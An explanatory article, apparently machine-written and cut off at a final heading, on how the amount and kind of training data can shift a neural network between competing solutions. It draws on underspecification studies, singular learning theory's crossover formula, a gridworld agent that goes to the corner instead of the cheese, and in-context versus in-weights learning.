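# Can more training data switch a model from one behavioral solution to a competing one?

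## What competing solutions are, and what counts as more data

Two neural networks can give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on other inputs. The same is true of one network at two points in its training. A network can usually fit its data in several ways, and which one it learns can change as the amount of data grows. Theorists have proved that such changes happen in certain idealised learners, and experimenters have measured them in small networks. It is less clear how far these findings apply to large language models.

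### Training, loss and distribution shift

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The smallest networks discussed below have about 50,000 weights, and large language models have billions. To train a network, a program feeds it a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the correct answers, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the outputs less wrong. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times.

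The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. In the commonest version the network assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the penalty on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for an input and $y_i$ for its correct answer. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. For a language model, the correct answer is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

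Developers first train a language model on a large body of text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most current alignment techniques work by reshaping a model's training data, and so control its inner workings only indirectly. This indirect control becomes a problem if the same data allow several solutions.

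Developers normally test a trained network on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in actual use come from a different source. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, so a classifier that looks only at the background does well on similar photographs but mislabels a water bird photographed on land.

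### Two rules for brackets

A much smaller problem shows the same thing more cleanly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label strings of brackets as acceptable or not. One rule that does the job is to count: accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A stricter rule is to check that the brackets nest properly. Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the number of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Then:

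- Equal-Count accepts the string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Nested accepts it if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree on ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. Any string that passes Nested also passes Equal-Count, so the rules disagree only on strings that pass Equal-Count but fail Nested. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training set.

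They trained 270 networks this way, varying the number of layers, a few other settings, and the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the training kind. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings of the missing kind. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, as counting would. Twenty-eight rejected at least nine in ten, as nesting would, though only three rejected every one. Most of the others fell in between, but 18 followed an unplanned rule, accepting a string if its first bracket was an opening one. Those 18 cannot have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because it mislabels half of the bad ones. One network can therefore follow different rules on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

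A *solution* here means a way of computing outputs that a network has learned, identified by its behavior on both training inputs and new ones. *Competing solutions* all do well on the training data but give different outputs on other inputs.

The general condition is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to any training procedure that could return many different predictors with equally good held-out performance. They distinguish it from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. For instance, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they find suspicious, so a classifier has to use the ink to fit such photographs as well as possible. Two identically trained classifiers should then fail in the same way, whereas under underspecification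 they fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction by changing little more than the random seed.

The differences can be very large. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but on pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in six speech-recognition runs that differed only in seed. Their error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings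 of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The run that scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst on the other collection.

Runs with widely spread scores may still have learned the same rule, with some applying it less consistently than others. The bracket networks are better evidence of distinct rules because their answers fall into recognisable clusters. They are also an unusually clean case because the two rules tie exactly on the training data. In language-model fine-tuning, the tie is more often approximate, with several rules reaching nearly the same training loss, as *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) points out.

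### Three meanings of "more data"

The bracket training set held 200,000 distinct strings, and each network went through it five times, so the *dataset size* is 200,000 strings and the *training length* is a million. The *diversity* is the number of kinds of string. For choosing between the two rules, there were only two kinds: strings that both rules accept and strings that both reject. Another 200,000 strings of those kinds would double the dataset size, but the labels would still fit both rules. Adding a few hundred labelled strings like ")(", which only one of the rules accepts, would barely change the dataset size or training length, but the labels would then fit only one rule.

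At first, repeating data works almost as well as adding fresh data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, write the number of tokens processed as $D = RU$, where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ is the number of passes over them (epochs). In their pretraining runs, a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The value fell on later passes, and fell fastest when training was short relative to model size. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare, repeating the text left the model with a higher loss than a single pass would have.

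The diversity of training data can vary while the amount stays fixed. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses two versions of Wikipedia text with equal token counts. One version leaves out sentences showing that a grammatical rule depends on sentence structure rather than word order, and the other adds such sentences. If models trained on the two versions generalise differently, the kind of text is responsible.

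The three quantities can also have opposite effects. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on draws from a fixed collection of urns, each with a different mix of balls. A network can predict the next ball by identifying which memorised urn the draws come from, or by estimating the mix directly from the draws so far. Only direct estimation works well for urns outside the collection. Training on more distinct urns moved the networks towards direct estimation, but with an intermediate number of urns, *longer training* moved them back towards identifying memorised urns. The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. "More data" can therefore make a model generalise or memorise within one experiment, depending on whether it means more distinct urns or longer training.

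Results also depend on what the experimenter measures. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on worked reasoning examples. At an equal number of updates, 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on mathematics and science tests. They counted correct final answers, which kept increasing while loss on held-out text got worse. Chai and Xiong, for whom a repeated token is at best about as good as a fresh one, measured held-out loss instead. Part of the gain in correct answers came from models finishing more of their answers: 89% after 32 passes, against only 24% after one.

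The effect on the spread between seeds also depends on the kind of increase. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean speech, the spread in their main fairness measure grew by a factor of 1.37. Training for three passes instead of one increased it by a factor of 1.20. Going to 960 hours with more varied recordings made the seed matter less on most measures, relative to the other setting they varied. That step changed both the amount and the variety of data, and a run intended to separate the two gave no significant result.

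### Switch, drift, new ability, forgetting

A *switch* is a change in which competing solution determines a model's behavior. For example, a bracket network has switched if it accepts ")(" and similar strings after 100,000 training strings but rejects them after a million, while labelling ordinary strings correctly throughout. The change can be sudden or gradual.

A *drift* is a steady change in how often a behavior appears, with no clear point where one solution replaces another. A chatbot that agrees with mistaken users in 10% of conversations, then 15%, then 20%, may be drifting, but averages can hide jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset a small language model's last layers 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored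 near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. The average over copies can rise gradually even when each copy is in one group or the other, and a researcher who trains only one copy per mix may see a sharp threshold that is partly due to chance. Telling a switch from a drift therefore requires looking at the distribution of results over many runs.

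The exam experiment is a case of a *new ability*, not a switch. In a switch, the old solution already does well on the training data. The copies that scored near zero had not learned the multiple-choice format at all, so they had no working solution to replace.

*Forgetting* is the loss of something the network could do before. It can resemble a switch, since old behavior disappears in both cases. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, then partly recovered without further training on those biographies, and later slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction, and subtracting that shift removed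 the collapse. Accuracy at a single moment therefore cannot distinguish an erased fact from a hidden one. Similarly, a solution that no longer governs behavior may still be present in the weights.

### What would show a switch

The basic evidence comes from training models on different amounts of data, with everything else held fixed, and testing them on inputs where the competing solutions disagree. D'Amour and colleagues call inputs designed to probe a predictor like this a *stress test*. Individual answers matter more than the total score. About 55% of the bracket test strings begin with a closing bracket, so a network that looks only at the first symbol rejects about 55% of them. That total could be mistaken for random guessing or a half-learned version of Nested, but the answers to individual strings show that the network follows a definite rule.

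Training loss cannot show whether a model has switched solutions, because it averages only over strings that occur in the training distribution. If two solutions give the same outputs on every training string, their losses are identical, even if they treat an unseen string such as ")(" differently. A model can therefore switch solutions while its loss stays flat. Something close to this happened in the bracket experiment, where the networks that ended up with the nesting rule often settled into it long after their accuracy on ordinary strings had passed 99%. A falling loss does not establish a switch either, because a network can lower its loss by becoming more exact or more confident within the same solution. Held-out loss has the same limitation if the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data.

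Looking inside the network can add to the behavioral evidence. Li and colleagues examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that set how much each position in the input contributes to a result. Some heads detected the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. The researchers could find the head using only ordinary strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of the badly nested strings had no such head, so its absence is weak evidence about how a network will treat them.

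The presence of a bracket-tracking head also doesn't show that the head helps a network apply the Nested rule. When Li and colleagues forced the heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of bracket-tracking head became worse at nesting, and networks with another type became better at it. The second type reliably indicated the Nested rule even though it worked against it. Such a correlation is enough to forecast behavior, but a claim about mechanism requires an intervention on the network's parts or its training data. Wang and Murfet (2026) intervened on training data in *Patterning* to steer networks between the two bracket rules.

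The bracket networks show that competing solutions exist and that ordinary tests miss them. They do not show why more data would ever move a network away from a solution that already works, whether the change would be toward the more reliable rule or away from it, or whether it could be predicted.

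## Why the preferred solution depends on the amount of data

More data can move a learner from a simple solution that already works to a more complex one that fits the data better. This happens because the penalty for a slightly worse fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, makes this precise for a Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner is an idealised learner that spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights instead of picking a single setting. In practice, developers train networks by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights described earlier, and it is an open question how far the theory applies to networks trained this way.

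### Probability over regions of weights

Before seeing any data, a Bayesian learner has a prior $\varphi(w)$, which is a probability density over weights $w$. After $n$ examples, it multiplies the density at each $w$ by the probability that $w$ gave to all the correct answers. That probability equals $\exp(-nL_n(w))$, because the loss $L_n(w)$ is the average negative log probability of the correct answers. The result is the posterior, a density proportional to $\exp(-nL_n(w))\varphi(w)$.

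Many settings of the weights compute nearly the same thing, so a solution corresponds to a region of weights and not to a single point. The posterior weight of a region $U$ is

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U \exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

and its share of the total is the probability that the learner gives to that solution. A region can have a large $Z_n$ because its best weights fit very well, or because it contains a great many weights that fit fairly well.

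It is easier to work with the free energy, $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$, a term borrowed from physics. (All logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.) Lower free energy means higher probability, and a gap of 1 between two regions means odds of about 2.7 to 1. In Watanabe (2024), *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, the free energy of a region whose best-fitting weights are $u$ takes the form

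$$F_n(U) = n\,L(u) + \lambda(U)\log n + \text{smaller terms}$$

The first term is the cost of misfit. The second is the cost of complexity, and $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*.

### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define $\lambda$ by counting low-loss weights. Take weights $u$ at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

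$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, the multiplicity. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. It therefore takes about $\lambda$ extra bits to specify the weights each time the permitted error is halved. A solution with a high $\lambda$ needs precisely set weights, while one with a low $\lambda$ leaves a lot of slack.

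For example, if the loss is $w^2$, the weights with loss below $\varepsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

| Loss near the minimum | Number of weights | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $a^2 + b^2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 2 | 1/2 (with $m = 2$) |
| $a^2b^4$ | 2 | 1/4 |

The first two are ordinary bowls, and a bowl in $d$ weights always has $\lambda = d/2$. In the other two, if $a = 0$ then $b$ can take any value without changing the loss, so more settings of the weights give low loss and $\lambda$ is smaller. Neural networks have this kind of redundancy too. For instance, if a network multiplies the output of an internal unit by zero, the weights feeding into that unit can take any value. Models with such redundancy are called singular, which is where the theory gets its name. $\lambda$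 measures complexity better than the number of weights does, because two solutions in the same network have the same number of weights but can have very different $\lambda$.

The $\lambda \log n$ term follows from the volume formula. Factoring $\exp(-nL(u))$ out of the integral for $Z_n(U)$ leaves the integrand $\exp(-n[L(w) - L(u)])$, which is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 where it is well above. The remaining integral is therefore roughly the volume $V(1/n)$, which is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}$ when $m = 1$. Its negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$ plus a constant. We can check this directly for the loss $w^2$, where the integral of $e^{-nw^2}$ is very nearly $\sqrt{\pi/n}$, whose negative logarithm is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ plus a constant.

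In other words, each extra example tightens the tolerance, and a solution with a high $\lambda$ loses volume faster as the tolerance tightens.

This sketch ignores random variation in the data, but Watanabe's proof accounts for it. Levine (2026) sets out the proof's conditions in *Math for AI Safety*. The examples must be independent draws from one source. The loss must be real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Near the best weights, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio must be at most a fixed multiple of its mean.

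### Deriving the crossover

Let A be a simple solution with a slightly worse fit and B a complex one with a better fit. Write $\Delta L = L_A - L_B$ for the loss difference and $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_B - \lambda_A$ for the complexity difference, so that both are positive. Subtracting the two free energies and dropping the smaller terms gives

$$F_n(A) - F_n(B) \approx n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda\,\log n$$

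While this is negative, A is more probable. Once it is positive, B is. The *crossover point* $n^*$ is where it equals zero:

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

Suppose the complexity difference is 50 and the loss difference is 0.01. Then $n^*/\log n^* = 5{,}000$, which gives $n^* \approx 54{,}500$ examples. If the loss difference is only 0.001, the ratio is 50,000 and $n^* \approx 671{,}000$. Making the advantage in fit ten times smaller postpones the crossover by a factor of about twelve. (The equation also has a solution just above $n = 1$, but a formula for large $n$ has no meaning there.)

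The probabilities change abruptly around the crossover because odds depend exponentially on free energy. In the first case, the odds are more than 90 to 1 in favour of A with 500 fewer examples than $n^*$, and about as high in favour of B with 500 more. Real data would blur this change somewhat, since the measured loss difference varies between random data sets and shifts the crossover. Theorists call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition. Watanabe remarks that these jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process is working properly.

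The learner also switches later than would be best for prediction. For a Bayesian learner confined to one region, the expected loss on new examples from the same source is about $L + \lambda/n$. B therefore has the lower expected loss once $n$ exceeds $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$, which is 5,000 examples in the first case. But the full posterior favours A until about 54,500 examples. Between those two points, the learner puts most of its probability on the solution that predicts less well. This illustrates Watanabe's general point that the region with the lowest free energy need not be the one that generalises best.

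Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same algebra to alignment by letting A be a simple but misaligned solution and B the complex behavior that developers intended. If B fits the data best, the learner will select it given enough data, but with less data it may end up with a simplified version of what developers asked for. However, the formula depends only on loss and complexity, not on what developers intended. As Levine points out, nothing in the theory guarantees that the selected solution is the intended behavior rather than a shortcut that mimics it on the training distribution. If the undesirable solution fit the data better, more data would favour that solution instead.

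### Why ties never reverse

If the two solutions fit equally well, $\Delta L = 0$ and the free energy difference is $-\Delta\lambda\log n$. The simpler solution is preferred, and more strongly as $n$ grows, so there is no crossover at any $n$. With a complexity difference of 50, each doubling of the data multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler solution by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. If one solution both fits better and is simpler, there is also no crossover, apart from effects of the smaller terms.

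The two bracket rules have exactly the same loss on their training strings, so for a Bayesian learner, more strings of the same kinds would only strengthen the preference for whichever rule has the lower $\lambda$. Reversing that preference requires strings on which the rules disagree. If one string in 1,000 were of that type, and the simple rule's loss on it were higher by 1, the average loss difference would be 0.001. With a difference of 50 in $\lambda$, the crossover would then come at about 671,000 strings. If one string in 100 were of that type, it would come at about 54,500.

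So greater diversity can create a loss difference where there was none, and the dataset size determines whether that difference outweighs the complexity penalty. These figures hold $\lambda$ fixed for simplicity. Lau and colleagues note that $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution, so changing the mix of examples can also change the complexity difference.

### A prediction for a network with 18 weights

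The formula describes the limit as $n$ goes to infinity, but a crossover happens at some finite $n$. Watanabe concedes that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. The derivation above also drops the smaller terms, including everything that depends on the prior. It is hard to tell from theory alone whether these approximations are harmless.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tested them on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six numbers to two and is trained to reconstruct the original numbers. Only one of the six is nonzero in each example. Twelve of the network's weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one per input, and the other six shift the outputs up or down.

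The solutions turn out to be regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the sixth input goes unrepresented. In the hexagon, all six inputs have a corner. The pentagon leaves three more directions in which the weights can vary freely, and each of these lowers $\lambda$ by 1/2:

| Solution | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

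Putting these values into the short crossover formula gives $1.5/0.02055 \approx 73$, which puts the crossover at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which was centred on zero and so gave the hexagon's larger weights less probability. This raised the predicted crossover to 601 examples.

They then drew samples from the actual posterior at many values of $n$, using ten random data sets for each. The majority of samples shifted from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The theory predicted the number of examples at this shift well, but only with the prior included. The short formula's prediction was about a quarter too low. Below about 400 examples, the researchers could no longer classify the samples reliably or trust the formula.

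However, the pentagon is hardly a rival rule in the sense of the bracket example, because it fails on one input in six and ordinary testing would reveal this.

### The same network under gradient descent

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on random batches of examples. They made several thousand passes over a fixed set of 1,000 examples. In many runs the loss fell in steps, with long plateaus at values matching the known polygons. The estimated $\lambda$ also moved in steps, rising each time the loss dropped. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss increases.

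But the pentagon-to-hexagon transition never appeared, even at 1,000 examples, where the free energy estimate favors the hexagon by more than 1,000 to 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by weights with high loss. The transition might also be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

They proposed that whenever gradient descent moves from one solution to another, there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions at some dataset size (the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*). The hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that never occur in training. Of the eight transitions they saw in training, their free energy curves supported a Bayesian counterpart for six. The analysis was inconclusive for the other two, whose Bayesian counterparts would occur at very small $n$, where slight changes in $\lambda$ or in the constants alter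 the result.

### How far gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference

A Bayesian learner compares all regions of weights at once, however far apart. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so where it ends up depends on where it started and what lies in between. The missing hexagon shows that this difference can matter even in a model with 18 weights.

The two also involve different senses of "more data", because $n$ in the formula is the dataset size, while a training run on a fixed dataset increases only the training length. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore separate the question of which region has the higher posterior probability from the question of when gradient descent moves between regions. They study small networks that first memorise arithmetic examples and much later learn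 the general rule, with no new data. In their account, both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly and the general one has the lower $\lambda$. The formula for ties should then favour the general solution throughout training, so the long delay has to come from the training process, and the crossover formula cannot predict how long it lasts.

Researchers disagree about how closely training resembles Bayesian inference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) is an early argument that the resemblance is close. It treats gradient descent with a constant step size as a random process that moves around a minimum, and shows that with suitable settings this process approximately samples from a posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared how often training arrived at particular functions with those functions' posterior probabilities, across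 several architectures and data sets. The posterior mostly determined which function training reached, while settings such as the batch size and learning rate had smaller effects.

By contrast, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a model in which gradient descent ends up confined to a one-dimensional line in a high-dimensional space of weights, while the posterior gives some probability to every region. The KL divergence between the two distributions, the standard measure of how much they differ, is therefore infinite.

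These results can be reconciled because Mingard compared the functions that networks compute, while the comparison in the solved model is between exact weights. Many different weights compute the same function, so training could reach weights very different from a Bayesian learner's and still arrive at similar functions with similar frequency. Comparing functions is more relevant to predicting behavior, but the agreement would need to hold for the specific pair of solutions in question, and rough agreement on average does not guarantee that.

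*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes a separate mechanism by which gradient descent could favour low $\lambda$. It studies a continuous version of gradient descent with random noise, starting from weights that already have zero loss. As the learning rate becomes very small, the noise pushes the weights along the zero-loss set. Take the loss $a^4b^2$, which is zero on the line $a = 0$, where $\lambda = 1/4$, and on the line $b = 0$, where $\lambda = 1/2$. In Larsson's heuristic analysis of this kind of example, weights that start on $b = 0$ wander along it until they reach the point where the lines cross, and then stay on $a = 0$. In general, the pull towards regions of lower $\lambda$ becomes extremely strong close to them.

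Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the training process converges to it. The analysis assumes that noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of real gradient descent. It also concerns movement among weights with equal loss, so it supports the claim about ties but provides little evidence about a crossover from a simpler solution to a better-fitting one.

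Training settings also matter. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on one data set, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the estimated $\lambda$ and improved test accuracy. The crossover formula includes none of these settings, so two developers with the same data could get solutions of different complexity.

### Regret and complexity in a gridworld

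In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than correct answers, so the loss defined earlier does not apply. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with regret, which is the gap between the average reward an agent earns and the best it could earn. The paper defines a generalised posterior proportional to $\exp(-nG_n(w))\varphi(w)$, where $G_n(w)$ is the regret estimated from $n$ episodes, and proves that this posterior's free energy has the same form as before. The crossover formula still applies, with the difference in regret replacing the difference in loss.

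The theorem assumes that no episode can earn more, even by luck, than an optimal agent would expect from the same starting position. Environments without randomness satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Any crossover involves at least one solution that is only locally optimal, and for such solutions the proof also needs a condition on variance that researchers must verify case by case.

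To test the idea, they trained a convolutional network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a 13 × 13 grid whose outer ring is wall. Reaching the cheese earns a reward, which shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ for every extra step. The cheese is at a random position in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

The setting $\alpha = 0$ is an exact tie. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward in every training episode, and Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Raising $\alpha$ above zero introduces episodes in which the two policies earn different rewards. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, training typically passed through three phases:

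| Phase | Policy | Mean estimated $\lambda$ (standard deviation, 25 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 (5.7) |
| 2 | Take a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 (47.0) |
| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) |

Regret stayed nearly flat within each phase and fell sharply between phases, while the estimated $\lambda$ jumped. The theory predicts this pattern if gradient descent behaves at all like the generalised posterior.

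The phase 2 policy is a better example of a competing solution than Chen and colleagues' pentagon. It is competent at reaching the corner and optimal whenever the cheese is there, but it misses the cheese in many other positions. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, stopping at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced an agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese-seeking agent its designer wanted. They conclude that, in general, an agent from earlier in training may be following a different policy rather than a less developed version of the final one.

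The sequence of phases depends on $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks at each of twelve combinations of the two. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ or $0.7$, every network went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. At $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, some did. The 25 runs in the table used the combination that most often produced both transitions, so they show the clearest version of the pattern.

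Late in phase 3, the estimated $\lambda$ drifted down in every run while behavior and regret barely changed. That fits the analysis of ties, in which only complexity distinguishes one set of weights from another once regret can fall no further.

The rise in $\lambda$ between phases gives only limited support to the Bayesian account. A policy that takes the cheese's position into account plausibly needs more precisely set weights than one that ignores it, so any theory in which agents learn easy policies before hard ones would predict the same stepwise rise. Correctly predicting *when* the transitions occur would be stronger evidence. Elliott and colleagues match $n$ to the number of episodes used so far in training, but they describe the exact relation between gradient descent and the posterior as an open problem.

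Neither experiment isolates the effect of dataset size, the quantity in the formula. Chen and colleagues' training runs all used 1,000 examples, so only the training length varied. In the gridworld, every batch contains new episodes, so dataset size and training length grow together. A direct test would train networks to completion by gradient descent on datasets of many sizes and check whether the solution changes near the predicted $n^*$.

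### What remains unproved for large models

Lau and colleagues ran their estimator on networks with up to 100 million weights, and on transformer language models, so complexity can be measured well beyond toy examples. Predicting a crossover is much harder because it requires the loss and $\lambda$ of both solutions, including one that the model has not yet learned. It also depends on a small difference between two values of $\lambda$ that may be large. If each $\lambda$ were around 5,000, a 1% error in one of them would be 50, as big as the complexity difference in the worked example above.

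It is also unclear what $n$ should be for a language model. The theorem assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend heavily on one another, and a model's training data usually come from a changing mixture of sources. Elliott and colleagues' version allows the source to change between episodes but still assumes that episodes are independent.

Even the definition of $\lambda$ may not fit the plateaus seen in training. The definition assumes a local minimum, where every small change to the weights leaves the loss equal or higher. Levine points out that in deep linear networks, a simplified type of network whose training dynamics can be solved exactly, the plateaus are saddles: the loss still falls in some directions, and the volume of nearby weights with equal or lower loss does not shrink to zero. An estimator will still return a number at a saddle, but the theorem does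 not apply there, so the number has no established meaning. Even for these linear networks, Levine lists it as an open problem to find the right replacement for $\lambda$ and prove that it rises as the loss falls.

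## Using the examples in the prompt or recalling stored answers

A transformer that has to label a handwritten character can find the label in its prompt if the prompt includes another labeled drawing of the same character. This is called *in-context learning*. If the transformer has seen the character often enough in training, it can also recall the label from its weights, which is called *in-weights learning*. Both solutions can label every training example correctly, and researchers have observed small transformers switch from one to the other.

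### The image-label task

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built their task from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class with its own label. A training sequence consists of eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight drawings belong to the query's class, so the network can copy the label from them. Another three belong to a single other class, so picking the most frequent label doesn't work. Each class keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can also learn to recall the label.

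Altered sequences can separate the two solutions. Suppose that in training class X always has label 23 and class Y always has label 24, and that the query is a drawing of X:

| Test | Prompt | Answer by copying | Answer by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X labelled 0, Y labelled 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Absent class | Other classes with their usual labels | No match to copy | 23 |
| Swapped labels | X labelled 24, Y labelled 23 | 24 | 23 |

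On the new-label test, the researchers compare only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so a network that ignores the prompt gets about half right. The swapped-label test is the most direct because the two solutions give definite and different answers.

### In-context learning that fades

The standard network had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 classes for up to 50 million steps, with 32 sequences per step. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak. When Singh and colleagues trained for longer, accuracy on the new-label test peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the absent-class test slowly rose. The training loss kept falling and accuracy on training sequences was 100%, so neither measure reflected the change.

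This is mainly an effect of training length. Fifty million steps amount to 1.6 billion sequences, which are almost all different because the drawings can be combined in about $10^{27}$ ways. But the sequences reuse the same 32,000 drawings, and each class is the query about a million times, so the network is trained repeatedly on the same 1,600 associations.

Dataset size also mattered, but its effect depended on whether the extra drawings added new classes or more examples of existing ones. More classes raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Going from 10 to 20 drawings per class also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 drawings, 12,800 classes of 20 preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 classes of 160. Making some classes moderately more frequent than others delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but when the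 imbalance was extreme, in-context learning never appeared. Model depth had no consistent effect.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squares of the weights to the loss. At moderate strengths, in-context learning lasted to the end of training, while in-weights learning appeared and then faded. At higher strengths, in-context learning faded again, and the network never learned to recall either. Singh and colleagues infer that copying needs smaller weights than recall. They also suggest that an unpenalised network would eventually switch to recall because a little attention always goes to the wrong examples, so copying can never produce quite as confident an answer. If both suggestions are right, the case resembles the trade-off between loss and complexity, though the size of the weights is not the same as $\lambda$.

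### The replacement is a hybrid

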